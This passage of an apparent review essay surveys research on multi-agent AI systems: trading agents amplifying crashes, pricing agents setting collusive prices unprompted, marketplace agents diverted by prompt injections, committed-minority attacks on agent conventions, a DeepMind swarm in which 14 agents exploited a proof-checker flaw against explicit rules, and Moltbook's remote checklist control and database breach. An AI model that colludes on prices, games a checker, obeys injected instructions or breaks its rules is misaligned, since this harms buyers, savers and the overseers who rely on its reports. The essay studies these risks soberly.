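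Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, recorded how three recent models traded a single holding, then simulated a market with hundreds of agents that made the same kinds of decision. In a crash the size of the one in 2010, the price fell by 9.2% without these agents and by 17.3% with 400 agents whose model sells when prices fall, as if r were about 0.47. One false headline crashed the market in every run with 400 agents, because each agent sold its whole holding in a single order and the orders arrived almost together. The size of these effects depends on how much the agents own relative to everybody else, which the designers of a simulation have to choose.

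Other simulations give conflicting results about how agents respond to price movements. According to *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), agents, like many human investors, expect recent trends to continue, but they act on their expectations much more consistently. That would increase r. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports that most models kept prices near the true value in an experiment that tends to produce bubbles when people take part. The agents' final wealth also varied less than that of human traders, which suggests that they traded more alike. Such a market could be calm as long as the agents' shared judgement was sound.

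Agents already trade with real money, though on a small scale. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) followed 3,505 user-funded accounts that traded cryptocurrency for 21 days, and later a group with about 100 agents active at a time. Both systems came from the same line of designs, and neither was large enough to threaten a major market. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that had applied standard measures of herding to live trading by agents, so how strongly they herd outside simulations is unknown.

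### High prices without an agreement

Selling agents can also harm buyers while the market looks stable. Two shops could each win customers by undercutting the other, but both may keep their prices high if each expects the other to cut prices in response. Economists call this tacit collusion, because the sellers never make an agreement.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested whether language models would set collusive prices without being asked to. Two GPT-4 agents each set the price of one firm's product for 300 rounds. Each agent could see up to 100 past rounds of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. Its main instruction was to maximise long-run profit. The instructions didn't mention collusion, explain how demand depended on price, or reveal that the rival was a program. The agents could communicate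 only through their prices, but agents in a real market might also find covert ways to communicate.

Each unit cost 1 to supply. The competitive price, at which neither firm could earn more by changing its own price alone, was 1.47. The monopoly price, which would maximise the two firms' combined profit, was 1.92. When both firms charge 1.92, each earns 33.75 per round. The demand formula in the experiment implies that a firm can then earn about 41 by cutting its price to 1.66, a gain of about 7, if its rival stays at 1.92. If the rival retaliates and both prices fall to 1.47, each firm earns 22.29, so a single round of retaliation loses the firm about 11, more than it gained from the cut.

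Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. One told agents not to take actions that "undermine profitability", and the other reminded them that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. With the reminder, prices in the last 50 rounds averaged 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. The profitability wording led to clearly higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price. A shopkeeper could choose either wording without intending to fix prices. The researchers also tried telling agents that early profits were better than later ones, which should make them worry less about retaliation, but the average price was again 1.69.

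To test whether concern about price wars kept prices up, the researchers returned to early rounds of completed runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised the agent's price by 0.04 on average, and a sentence about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. The concern does affect prices, but the effect is small compared with the gap between the agents' prices and the competitive level, which was 0.22 even for the lower-priced agents. The agents also retaliated only weakly. Under the wording that led to higher prices, a price cut of 0.10 by one firm was associated with a cut of about 0.01 by the other in the next round.

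In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-5.2 with the wording about profitability. Prices averaged 1.79, or 22% above the competitive level, so the behaviour was not limited to one early model.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found an increase of the same size when two agents running on DeepSeek-R1 both aimed for long-run profit and had the same access to price data. They then varied the sellers. In the table, "patient" agents were told to maximise profit over a long period and "short-sighted" agents over a short one.

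| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less access to price data | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one on a larger model than the other | 21% |
| One patient agent and an older type of learning program | 2–8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
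| Five patient agents | 3% |

The results are reassuring for markets with many different sellers, but many local markets have only two or three, like those of the German petrol stations whose margins rose after they adopted pricing algorithms. Sellers may also become more alike if they buy their pricing agents from the same supplier. Using different models does not reliably prevent collusion, since the agent on the larger model tended to set a high price and the one on the smaller model followed.

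The way a firm connects a model to its pricing can also affect whether prices stay high. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a harsher market, in which all customers buy from the cheapest seller. Agents that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every round kept prices high. When two competing agents instead worked from summaries of past profits and updated their pricing plans only every 25 rounds, prices moved towards the competitive level. An inspector who examined only the model and its instructions could therefore miss the cause of high prices. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion", which has a specific meaning in competition law.

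### Buyers and sellers in a simulated marketplace

The pricing experiments used a formula in place of customers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market from Microsoft in which agents act for both customers and businesses. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, either restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent searches for businesses, asks them about prices and features, receives offers and pays for one. The purchase counts as a success only if it includes everything the customer wanted, such as a particular dish and outdoor seating.

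Every model tested strongly favoured the first offer it received. Agents accepted it between 60% and 100% of the time, and in most cases almost never chose the third. In the least biased case, GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, agents chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, so businesses in such a market would gain more from replying faster than from improving what they sell.

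Agents made worse choices when given longer lists of options. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however long the list was.

The researchers also let some businesses put misleading text in their descriptions, such as invented awards, fake reviews, warnings about competitors or prompt injections. These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, although the strongest injection had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. With GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, injections often diverted every payment to the dishonest business. Ordinary sales tricks also worked on these models, particularly GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. The resistance of some models suggests that developers can reduce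 this problem, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also among the models that always accepted the first offer in some experiments.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may compare offers more patiently. Buyers and sellers also didn't learn from earlier purchases, so the experiment can't show whether businesses would start a race for speed or whether their agents would learn to keep prices high.

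### How agents could improve markets

Magentic Marketplace also provides some of the best evidence in favour of agents. When the search tool gave customers' agents the three businesses that best matched each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. With a more realistic search tool, the leading commercial models still did better than a shopper who picked the cheapest restaurant serving the right dishes without knowing its other features. Agents can ask about these features, whereas a person would have to phone each restaurant. Small businesses that are hard to find or describe could benefit as much as their customers.

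Agents could also make exchanges that are too small or too complicated for people to bother with. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two agents trying to book the same holiday accommodation for their users. One user cares more about the place, so the other user's agent gives way in return for a payment, which it can spend on something its own user values more. The agents in the restaurant example could do the same with the tables they were holding. In financial markets, the simulation by Ross and colleagues suggests that agents with accurate information would correct wrong prices faster.

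These gains may be unevenly spread. Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable agents negotiate better deals for their users. They expect "high-frequency negotiation", in which agents bargain far more often than people could, so a small advantage in each deal could add up. People who can afford only a basic agent might lose a little many times a day without noticing. The evidence on pricing points to another limit, since checking every shop in seconds helps a buyer little if all the shops' agents have settled on the same high price.

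### Open and closed agent economies

The damage a failure does depends on what the agents' market is connected to. Tomašev and colleagues classify agent economies in two ways. An economy is intentional if somebody designs it for a purpose, and emergent if it arises as people adopt agents. It is permeable if it and the ordinary economy can affect each other, and impermeable if they can't.

Magentic Marketplace is intentional (built on purpose) and impermeable (sealed off from the human economy), so nobody loses money when an agent there overpays for dinner. The cryptocurrency agents that Barton and colleagues studied trade with their users' money, so their losses are real. Tomašev and colleagues expect that, unless somebody intervenes, a large economy will develop that is emergent and permeable. Agents would then take part in the markets that people already use, where a flash crash among agents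 could wipe out people's savings.

An agent economy completely sealed off from the human one would be safe but useless, since its agents could never book a real hotel room. Its designers therefore have to decide how much to let through. Tomašev and colleagues propose, for example, giving agents a separate currency and controlling its exchange for ordinary money. If the currency collapsed, agents might stop trading with each other, but the controls would slow the spread of losses to banks and shops. These controls would give less protection as more of the economy came to depend on what the agents traded.

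How permeable the whole agent economy becomes depends on everyone who connects an agent to a bank account, a shop or an exchange, so no single company or government can decide it. A company that kept its own agents in a closed market would make the wider economy only slightly safer, and its customers would miss any better deals outside.

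## How groups of agents acquire conventions, goals and abilities of their own

Trading agents can come to behave alike because they all watch the same prices. Agents that deal with only one partner at a time can too, because each adjusts to the partners it meets. The simplest result is a convention, an arbitrary habit worth following only because others follow it, such as driving on the right.

### How a convention forms

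Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether language models develop conventions with nobody in charge. They used the naming game, a standard model of how people come to share a word for something. A program repeatedly picks two agents at random, and each chooses a letter from a list of ten without knowing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent has a record of its last five games. Its instructions don't mention a wider group, and it earns nothing extra if everybody agrees.

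Most groups had 24 agents, all running on the same model. At first, partners seldom chose the same letter. Several letters were popular for a while, then one took over, and from then on every agent chose it. Groups running on Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed by round 15, while the older Llama-2-70B took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, in about as many rounds as the small ones.

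### Biases that appear only in the group

All the letters were equally good, so each should have won about equally often, but some won far more often than others. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, "A" always won because individual agents preferred it from the start, a bias that a test of one agent would have detected.

Other biases were hard to detect by testing agents individually. In one experiment, the list contained only Q and M. When Ashery and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-70B for its first choice 10,000 times, it chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance, but groups of these agents tended to settle on M.

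The agents came to favor M because of how they reacted to failure. After one successful game, an agent almost always repeated its letter, and after one failure it almost always switched. Neither reaction depended on which letter it was, and choices in the second game were still about even. But after two failures, an agent that had tried M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while one that had tried Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. By the third game, 56% of choices were M. An agent that chose M then had a 56% chance of matching its partner, against 44% for one that chose Q, so agents remembered more successes with M, and more of them came to choose it.

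Each agent already had this bias in its response to particular histories, so a tester who supplied the right history could have found it without running a group. But there are many histories to try. When two agents each choose between two letters, a game has four possible outcomes, so a memory of five games can take 4⁵ = 1,024 forms. With ten letters, it can take 100⁵, or ten billion. Running the group is a practical way to find out which histories arise and matter.

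### How few agents can overturn a convention

Ashery and colleagues then tested how firmly a group holds to its convention. They began with agents that remembered only one letter and added a "committed minority" that always chose the other. In experiments with people, Centola and colleagues (2018) had found that a minority of about 25% could change a group's convention.

For language models, the share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention depended on the model and on which letter the group had started with. Among Llama-3-70B agents, 2% was enough, which in those groups of 48 means a single agent. Llama-2-70B agents gave up their preferred letter only when 67% of the group was committed to the other one. Groups of Llama-3.1-70B agents abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents. The 2% figure may be low partly because the Llama-3-70B agents remembered three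 games instead of five, and a shorter memory should make a convention easier to forget.

This method is simpler than the attacks that spread through documents and messages, because it needs no hidden instruction. A committed agent only repeats a letter, so a filter that looks for hidden instructions would find none. An attacker trying to change a convention would still need to know how strongly the model favours it. Thresholds range from 2% to 67%, so a threshold measured on one model is of little use for predicting another's.

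The experiment leaves out much of what would matter in practice. The partners met at random, every agent in a group ran on the same model, and all four models are now old. Above all, it made no difference to the agents which letter won, so none had a reason to resist it.

### Cheats and objectors among 100 agents

*A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (Paglieri et al., 2026), from Google DeepMind, describes how a practice spread among agents whose instructions prohibited it. The researchers gave 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro a set of 71 mathematical statements to prove, intending to study how the agents would collaborate.

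Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that the statements ranged from simple problems to unsolved conjectures. A program checked each submission, and the first accepted proof of a statement closed it to the other agents. The agents could post on a public board, send each other private messages and read a shared library, to which the system added every accepted proof. Their instructions prohibited cheating and warned that it would earn no credit.

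In the first 57 minutes, the agents solved 37 problems properly. Then one agent found a flaw in the checking program that let it pass off worthless proofs as real ones. Its submissions went into the library like any others, and agents that were looking there for good techniques copied the trick. In 27 minutes, the group "solved" all 34 remaining problems. The agents had divided into four groups:

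| Number of agents | Response |
|---|---|
| 9 | Ignored the rule and used the trick |
| 5 | Held back at first, then used it |
| 24 | Refused to use it and objected |
| 62 | Never learned of it and kept working on real proofs |

The five agents that converted to cheating had learned from their surroundings that the rule against it meant little. Some saw the false proofs in the library and concluded that the threat of detection was a bluff. Others had spent a long time on an honest proof, but a cheat closed the problem first. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent wrote that it needed to "accelerate my cheating speed now!"

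The objectors acted without any prompting. One checked the library, warned three others privately and stopped proving theorems in protest. Another confirmed that the trick worked, declined to use it, posted a public warning and left. Several suggested fixes. But their complaints went to an address that nobody monitored during the run, and the agents had no way to challenge a proof, remove it from the library or penalise whoever had submitted it.

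Of the 38 agents that knew about the trick, 24 (63%) rejected it. The other 14 could still use up the supply of problems without persuading anyone, because each false proof closed a problem for all 100 agents. One cheat might have managed it with more time. The boycott may even have helped the cheats, since honest agents that stopped work left them more problems. In the naming game, by contrast, a single stubborn agent had to change its partners' behaviour before the group's outcome changed.

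Five of the 14 cheats are better evidence of a group effect than the other nine, which disregarded the rule as soon as they had a way to break it. The model itself, rather than the group, seems to explain those nine. A participant in the forum discussion also blamed the model for the attack on Hugging Face, but according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an agent in that attack gave its peers' participation as a reason to carry on.

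The group also influenced the nine, because most of them learned the trick from another agent. Only one of the 100 agents had found and exploited the flaw by the time others began copying. A tester who ran one agent for an hour would therefore most likely have seen honest mathematics, and would not have learned what that agent would do after finding the trick in a library. All 100 agents ran on the same model, so their assigned personas, chance or what each happened to read must explain why some cheated and others objected.

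The Next Web adds that the behaviour recurred in independent runs. It is less clear how often such agents would object in ordinary work, because at least one agent that objected guessed that the researchers had planted the problems to test its honesty. A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual.

Paglieri and colleagues argue that fixing the checker would not be enough, because agents would then look for the next flaw. They also point out that the channels that spread the trick let other agents discover and denounce it. That is a fair argument against cutting off all communication, particularly as agents without an approved channel have sometimes made their own, which is harder to monitor. It is a weaker argument for the library, which displayed false proofs before anything except the faulty checker had reviewed them.

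### Patchwork AGI

The mathematicians shared a trick that any one of them could have used alone, but a group may also do things that none of its members can do. Tomašev and colleagues hypothesize a "patchwork AGI", a network of agents that can together perform any task that people routinely perform. Agents would pass each task to whichever of them had the best skills or tools for it, and break up tasks that none could handle alone. A research institute solves problems that span several disciplines in a similar way. The network might have a coordinator, or its members might buy each other's services.

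Software agents have some advantages over an institute. They can exchange large amounts of information quickly, and one coordinator can deal with every member directly, so the group needs fewer layers of management. If many agents are copies of one model, they may also have fewer conflicting aims. Tomašev and colleagues add that the network could include people. In their view, it would still be patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives and hired people only for narrow jobs such as manual work.

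They expect a network for economic reasons. The most capable models cost too much to use for every job, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough, and developers supply specialised agents to meet the demand. Suppose, with invented prices, that a firm has 1,000 tasks a day and a top model does each for $1. A specialised agent costs 5 cents per attempt, handles 950 of the tasks and passes the other 50 to the top model. Using only the top model costs $1,000 a day. Trying the specialised agent first costs $50 for its attempts and $50 for the tasks it passes on, a total of $100.

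One strong and cheap model could, however, make the network unnecessary. If the top model's price fell to 10 cents, the firm would pay $100 for using it throughout and $55 for the combination, so it would still keep the specialised agent. At 5 cents, the top model would cost $50 and the combination $52.50, so the firm would drop the specialised agent. Tomašev and colleagues reply that specialised models may get cheaper too and stay slightly less expensive. That is plausible and would explain why a varied market of agents might survive, but it doesn't explain why that market would reach general intelligence before any single model did. In the example, the network can do all 1,000 tasks only because it includes a model that could have done them alone.

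Progress in single models has made this gap in the argument more important. When Tomašev and colleagues wrote, most models could not complete software tasks that take a skilled person more than three hours, and they cited such limits as evidence that each model's skills were patchy. By late 2026 the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a person a day or more. Their abilities are still uneven, so a network could make up for a single model's weaknesses, but there are fewer of them. The economic argument is now a better reason to expect large networks of agents than to expect general intelligence to appear first in such a network.

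How fast such a network grows also depends on the cost of connecting agents to each other and to a firm's existing work. Tomašev and colleagues expect the network to stay sparse while that cost is high. If common standards bring it close to zero, adoption could outpace the safety measures they propose. A better program for coordinating the agents could also suddenly make the whole network more capable, even if no individual agent improved.

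Nobody would announce the arrival of a patchwork AGI, so researchers have suggested signs to watch for. The main one is that groups routinely solve problems that no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. Observers could also track how hard a task the best groups can complete, how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities, and whether some agents form lasting clusters that exchange a lot of information. The same signs apply to harmful abilities. Models that each seem safe can sometimes complete a dangerous task together, as in Jones and colleagues' experiment on vulnerable code, so testing each model separately can understate what the group can do.

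To establish the main sign, researchers must compare a group with its best member and with the same agents working separately. Otherwise they may mistake the benefit of more attempts for the benefit of cooperation. If one agent has a 10% chance of solving a problem, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 agents that never communicate will solve it (1 − 0.9²⁰). The DeepMind experiment included no such comparison, so we can't tell whether working together helped the agents produce the 37 genuine proofs.

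Anthropic made a comparison of this kind in computer security. It gave 45 agents a shared forum, asked them to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects and review each other's findings, and compared them with agents working in parallel in the usual way. Anthropic says that true multi-agent systems are still at an early stage and that agents have difficulty when they must treat one another as peers. Such systems are still some way from the fluid division of labour that patchwork AGI would require.

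### What it would mean for a group to have a goal

A group with unusual abilities is more worrying if it also pursues a goal, but it is hard to say when a statement like "the company wants to expand" is more than a metaphor. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes that a group counts as a collective agent if an observer can predict its behaviour by treating it as a single agent that rationally pursues a goal. The members need not intend this or know about it.

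The prediction has to hold when circumstances change, and not only for behaviour that the observer has already seen. The formal version uses two models, a detailed one of all the members and a simple one with a single agent in their place. An observer makes some change, y, in the detailed model, works out what the members do, and translates the outcome into the terms of the simple model. Call this translation τ. The observer then translates the change itself, which gives ω(y), and works out what the single agent would do. The simple model is valid if both routes lead to the same result for every change that the observer can translate:

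τ(outcome of the detailed model after y) = outcome of the simple model after ω(y)

Where chance is involved, the two sides must have the same probabilities. Jørgensen and colleagues also exclude trivial goals, because a stone behaves like an agent that is equally satisfied with everything. To count as an agent, a system must change its strategy in at least some circumstances.

The first example is a common design for learning programs that has two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor chooses actions that the critic will rate highly, and the critic tries to rate each action accurately. Neither aims to earn rewards. Suppose action A earns a reward 30% of the time and action B 80%. The critic learns to rate B higher, and the actor chooses B. If A later starts earning a reward 90% of the time, the critic revises its ratings and the actor switches to A. An observer who treated the pair as a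 single agent seeking rewards would have predicted both choices.

Conversely, agents can share a goal and still fail the test. For example, suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each receives two points if both choose 1, one point if both choose 0, and nothing if their choices differ. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick 1 and 1. Two separate agents may get stuck at 0 and 0, because either would lose its point by switching alone. If each expected the other to respond to its move, they would reach 1 and 1 and count as a collective agent. Giving every agent in a team the same objective therefore does not guarantee that the team will act on it.

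Jørgensen and colleagues also turned the definition into a measurement. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, and each country's citizens voted on how much pollution to allow. The researchers changed citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. They compared these predictions with a baseline that always predicted no change.

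| Voting method | Reduction in prediction error |
|---|---|
| Payments make honest voting worthwhile, and the country picks the level with the greatest total benefit | 95.0% |
| The median vote wins | 88.6% |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | −9.3% |

Under the first method, each country is mathematically guaranteed to behave exactly like a single agent, so the missing 5% must come from errors in estimating its goal. The median vote scores nearly as well. When a random citizen decides, treating the country as an agent gives worse predictions than assuming no change at all. Whether the same 1,000 citizens act something like five agents therefore depends on the rules for combining their choices.

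It would be useful for safety to prove that a group is not a collective agent, and Jørgensen and colleagues offer one such proof. If the members' strategies never respond to changes elsewhere in the system, and the simple model retains everything that the group's choices depend on, the group cannot be a non-trivial agent. They suggest that such results could help with AI debate, a safety method in which two models argue against each other so that a judge can find the flaws in both cases. Debate fails if the two models begin to act as one agent with some other aim. However, the proof does not cover agents that adapt to each other, which cause the most concern. Jørgensen and colleagues present the voting study as a proof of concept and have not yet applied the method to agents built on language models.

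### Measuring what agents contribute jointly

Riedl has tested such agents with a different measure, which detects whether agents complement each other but doesn't identify a goal. The measure comes from information theory and divides the information two agents' behaviour gives about an outcome into three kinds. Information is unique if only one agent provides it, redundant if either would provide it, and synergistic if it is available only from both together.

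Suppose two agents each toss a fair coin, and the outcome of interest is whether the coins match. One coin alone reveals nothing about this, while the two together settle it, so all the information is synergistic. If both agents instead hold copies of a report that states the outcome, it is all redundant. In general, for agents X₁ and X₂ and an outcome Y,

total information about Y = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

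Researchers can measure only three quantities from the data, which are the information from each agent alone and from both together. There are four unknowns, so researchers must also choose a definition of redundancy. One common definition is the smaller of the two agents' individual amounts. For the coins, this correctly gives zero redundancy and one bit of synergy, but definitions can disagree in other cases.

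*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied the measure to a game in which ten agents each guess a whole number and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents don't know how many others are playing or what the others guessed, and learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. Agents that all reason alike do badly. If the target is 304 and everybody guesses 30, the sum is 300. If everybody then moves up to 31, the sum is 310, so the group can succeed only if some agents change their guesses while others keep theirs.

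Riedl ran 600 such groups on GPT-4.1, 200 in each of three versions. In the first, the agents received only the rules. In the second, each agent also had a persona with an occupation, personality and values. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

All three versions showed signs of synergy, meaning that the group's current error predicted its next error better than the individual guesses could. Only the third had stable coordination towards the target. Its agents took on lasting roles, with some consistently guessing higher than others, and the guesses of any three agents helped predict the group's next error. Riedl concludes that the wording of instructions can turn a collection of agents into an integrated group.

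The data support a more modest version of that conclusion. When Riedl tested the groups one at a time for synergy in predicting the group's error, only about 3.5% passed, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. The evidence for synergy comes from pooling all the groups, which can detect an effect too faint to establish in any one of them. The three versions also succeeded about equally often, so better coordination did not clearly improve results. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, though groups with both did better. Riedl doesn't claim that ten agents outperform one at this game, and each extra member lowered a group's odds of success by about 8%.

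In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue that researchers should call a group's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about the outcome of the task. This would make a loosely used term more precise, but it is a poor guide to danger. If thousands of trading agents sell at once because they have read the same false headline, anyone could predict what the rest will do from the behaviour of one. The information is almost entirely redundant, so the crash would barely count as emergent under this definition.

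The full calculation also becomes unmanageable with six or more agents, because its number of terms grows so fast. Riedl and Rosas therefore recommend shortcuts, such as examining pairs or small subsets, which can miss patterns that involve many agents at once.

The cheating mathematicians show what a fuller investigation would take. An observer could describe the 100 agents as one agent that wanted accepted proofs and didn't care whether they were sound. That fits what happened, but so does the simpler account in which 14 agents cheated and 24 tried to stop them. Under the test Jørgensen and colleagues propose, the observer would have to change something, such as repairing the checker or answering the complaints, and see which account predicted the group's response. Google DeepMind could do that because it ran all 100 agents, but nobody runs all the agents in a multi-principal system.

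## What has happened where agents already meet online

Outside the laboratory, researchers can rarely rerun the same agents with one thing changed. They have to work from posts, edits and logs, often without being able to tell who wrote them. The largest such record comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026.

### How Moltbook works

Moltbook resembles the discussion site Reddit. Agents post in topic-based communities, comment on each other's posts and vote them up or down. People are supposed only to watch. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, the program that also ran the assistants in the *Share-Borne AI Virus* experiments.

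*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) describes how agents take part in Moltbook. An agent's owner installs a file of Moltbook instructions, which tell the agent to download a checklist from Moltbook's server at regular intervals and carry out the steps, such as reading the latest posts and perhaps writing a comment. Agents earn nothing by taking part and post because the checklist includes posting. The interval between downloads was a few hours at first, but Moltbook shortened it to 30 minutes on 5 February.

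Thousands of owners have therefore let a server they do not control instruct their agents up to 48 times a day. This works much like a prompt injection, except that the owners agreed to it. Anyone who gained control of the checklist could reach all these agents at once, so an attack would not need an R0 above 1.

Moltbook's early security was poor. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said that an AI assistant had written all the code. Within days of the site's launch, the security company Wiz found that anyone could read and alter its database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the database held 1.5 million tokens that each gave control of an agent's account, 35,000 email addresses, and private messages, some of which contained keys to other services. An outsider could have edited any post to put instructions in front of thousands of agents. Moltbook fixed the flaws within hours of hearing from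 Wiz, but the site was offline for about 44 hours and every agent needed new credentials. Meta agreed to buy the site on 10 March and now owns it. Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Moltbook's team was to join Meta's Superintelligence Labs.

### How many agents and how many people

Moltbook's membership figures are a poor guide to how many agents were active. When Wiz examined the database, the 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each, and a simple script could have registered millions more. In June the site listed 2.9 million agents, but human owners had verified only 206,839 of them. In 40 days of data ending on 9 March, Zerhoudi and colleagues found 120,811 accounts that had posted. Most agents (96.5%) had stopped posting more than two days before the data collection ended.

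Zerhoudi and colleagues also found 106,916 accounts on X, formerly Twitter, that owners had linked to their agents. Nearly all of these had a single agent, so they conclude that Moltbook had no bot farms. That conclusion is too strong, because one person can open many X accounts, and 71% of the linked accounts had neither a profile picture nor a description.

### Shallow conversations

The same study found very little conversation in 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments. About 60% of posts received no comments. Where agents did comment, 86% of threads contained no reply to a reply, and 91% of authors never returned to their own thread. Only 3.3% of the links between agents ran in both directions, compared with 22–60% on human platforms. A classifier found that 65% of comments had no connection in argument to the posts they answered, and the travel community had no posts about travel.

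Moltbook changed its instructions several times during the 40 days, so Zerhoudi and colleagues could compare behaviour before and after.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Agents check the site every 30 minutes instead of every few hours | 90% of posts get a comment | 32% |
| 8 February | New agents may do only a limited amount in their first 24 hours | 33 actions on the first day | 4 |
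| 14 February | Agents must not promote cryptocurrency in the main community | 24,055 cryptocurrency posts a day there | 4,167 |
| 25 February | New posts require a puzzle meant to keep people out, and agents may follow others more freely | 12,176 posts a day | 31,629 |
| About 1 March | Agents should not post just because some time has passed | 33,868 posts a day | 17,616 |

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that firm limits change agents' behaviour at once, while general advice has no effect until it becomes a step in the checklist. The 8 February limits fit this conclusion well. The other comparisons are weaker evidence because activity on the site was rising and falling for other reasons. Cryptocurrency posts in the main community fell by 83% after the ban, but the study's figures imply that all other posts there fell by about 79%, so the ban explains little of the drop. When the checklist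 finally told agents to upvote whatever they enjoyed, the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%.

The instructions may also explain why agents didn't talk for longer. Until about 1 March, the checklist never told them to look for replies to their own posts. It then made this their first priority, with no visible effect, but the data end a few days later. The agents may also have stopped talking because they had nothing to achieve together. The 100 agents that copied a mathematical trick from each other within half an hour had problems to solve, and reading each other's work helped. Moltbook is therefore weak evidence that agents are incapable of sustained cooperation.

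### Instructions and warnings

Agents on Moltbook often tell each other to do things. In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) examined 39,026 posts by 14,490 agents and found that 18.4% contained words that urge an action, such as "run", "must" or "how to". Replies to these posts were more likely than replies to other posts to include a warning, for example that something was unsafe. Manik and Wang see these warnings as an early form of social regulation without human oversight.

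The evidence for that is thin. Their word list would also pick out a post that recommended a poem, and they had no way to know whether any agent followed an instruction. They probably missed most replies, because they had 5,712 comments, about one for every seven posts, while the larger dataset has about five per post. The warnings may also come from training rather than a community norm. Developers train models to warn about risky actions, and an agent that had never visited Moltbook would probably have given the same warning.

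In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and report that the agents adopted and enforced the norms of particular communities. Zerhoudi and colleagues found no evidence of enforcement. Only 1,084 of the 6.7 million comments received a downvote, and the ten accounts that produced the most toxic, manipulative or malicious material collected 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. The disagreement between the studies is partly about what counts as enforcement. Agents may well object in words, but on Moltbook an objection seldom had consequences for the offender, and a warning protects other agents only if they act on it.

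Some posts contained prompt injections, and a few included instructions to copy them. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched 1.4 million posts, written up to 18 March, for text that had spread from agent to agent. Several clusters looked like outbreaks. The most prominent was an advertisement for a community called "askmoltys", which included an instruction to pass it on. But in every cluster, one or a few agents had written most of the posts, and other agents had reposted little. This suggests an R0 below 1, though the researchers call their analysis rough. The analysis also could not detect agents that obeyed an instruction without reposting it.

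### Who wrote the posts

Moltbook became famous for posts in which agents seemed to act on their own initiative, claiming to be conscious, founding a religion called Crustafarianism, writing manifestos against humanity and discussing a secret language. However, people could post as agents, and the site initially had no way to detect this. In February it introduced a puzzle meant to keep people out, but a person can get an AI to solve it.

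*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the timing of posts to try to separate the agents' own activity from human intervention. An agent that follows its schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person may prompt it at any time. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average length. Suppose two agents each post six times, one with gaps of 4, 4, 5, 3 and 4 hours and the other with gaps of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16 hours. Both average four hours, but the first scores about 0.16 and the second 1.5. Li classified accounts scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced.

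The data covered fourteen days and 55,932 agents, of which 9,838 had posted at least five times. Li classified 15.3% of these as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, and left the rest undecided.

These percentages are less reliable than they look, because an agent may post irregularly even when no one is directing it. Its owner's computer may be switched off at night, or it may find nothing to post about. The 44-hour shutdown also fell within the fourteen days. An agent that posted every four hours except for one 48-hour gap around the shutdown would score about 1.1 and count as human-influenced, unless Li excluded that gap. Moltbook's switch to more frequent checks on 5 February would also have made schedules look irregular.

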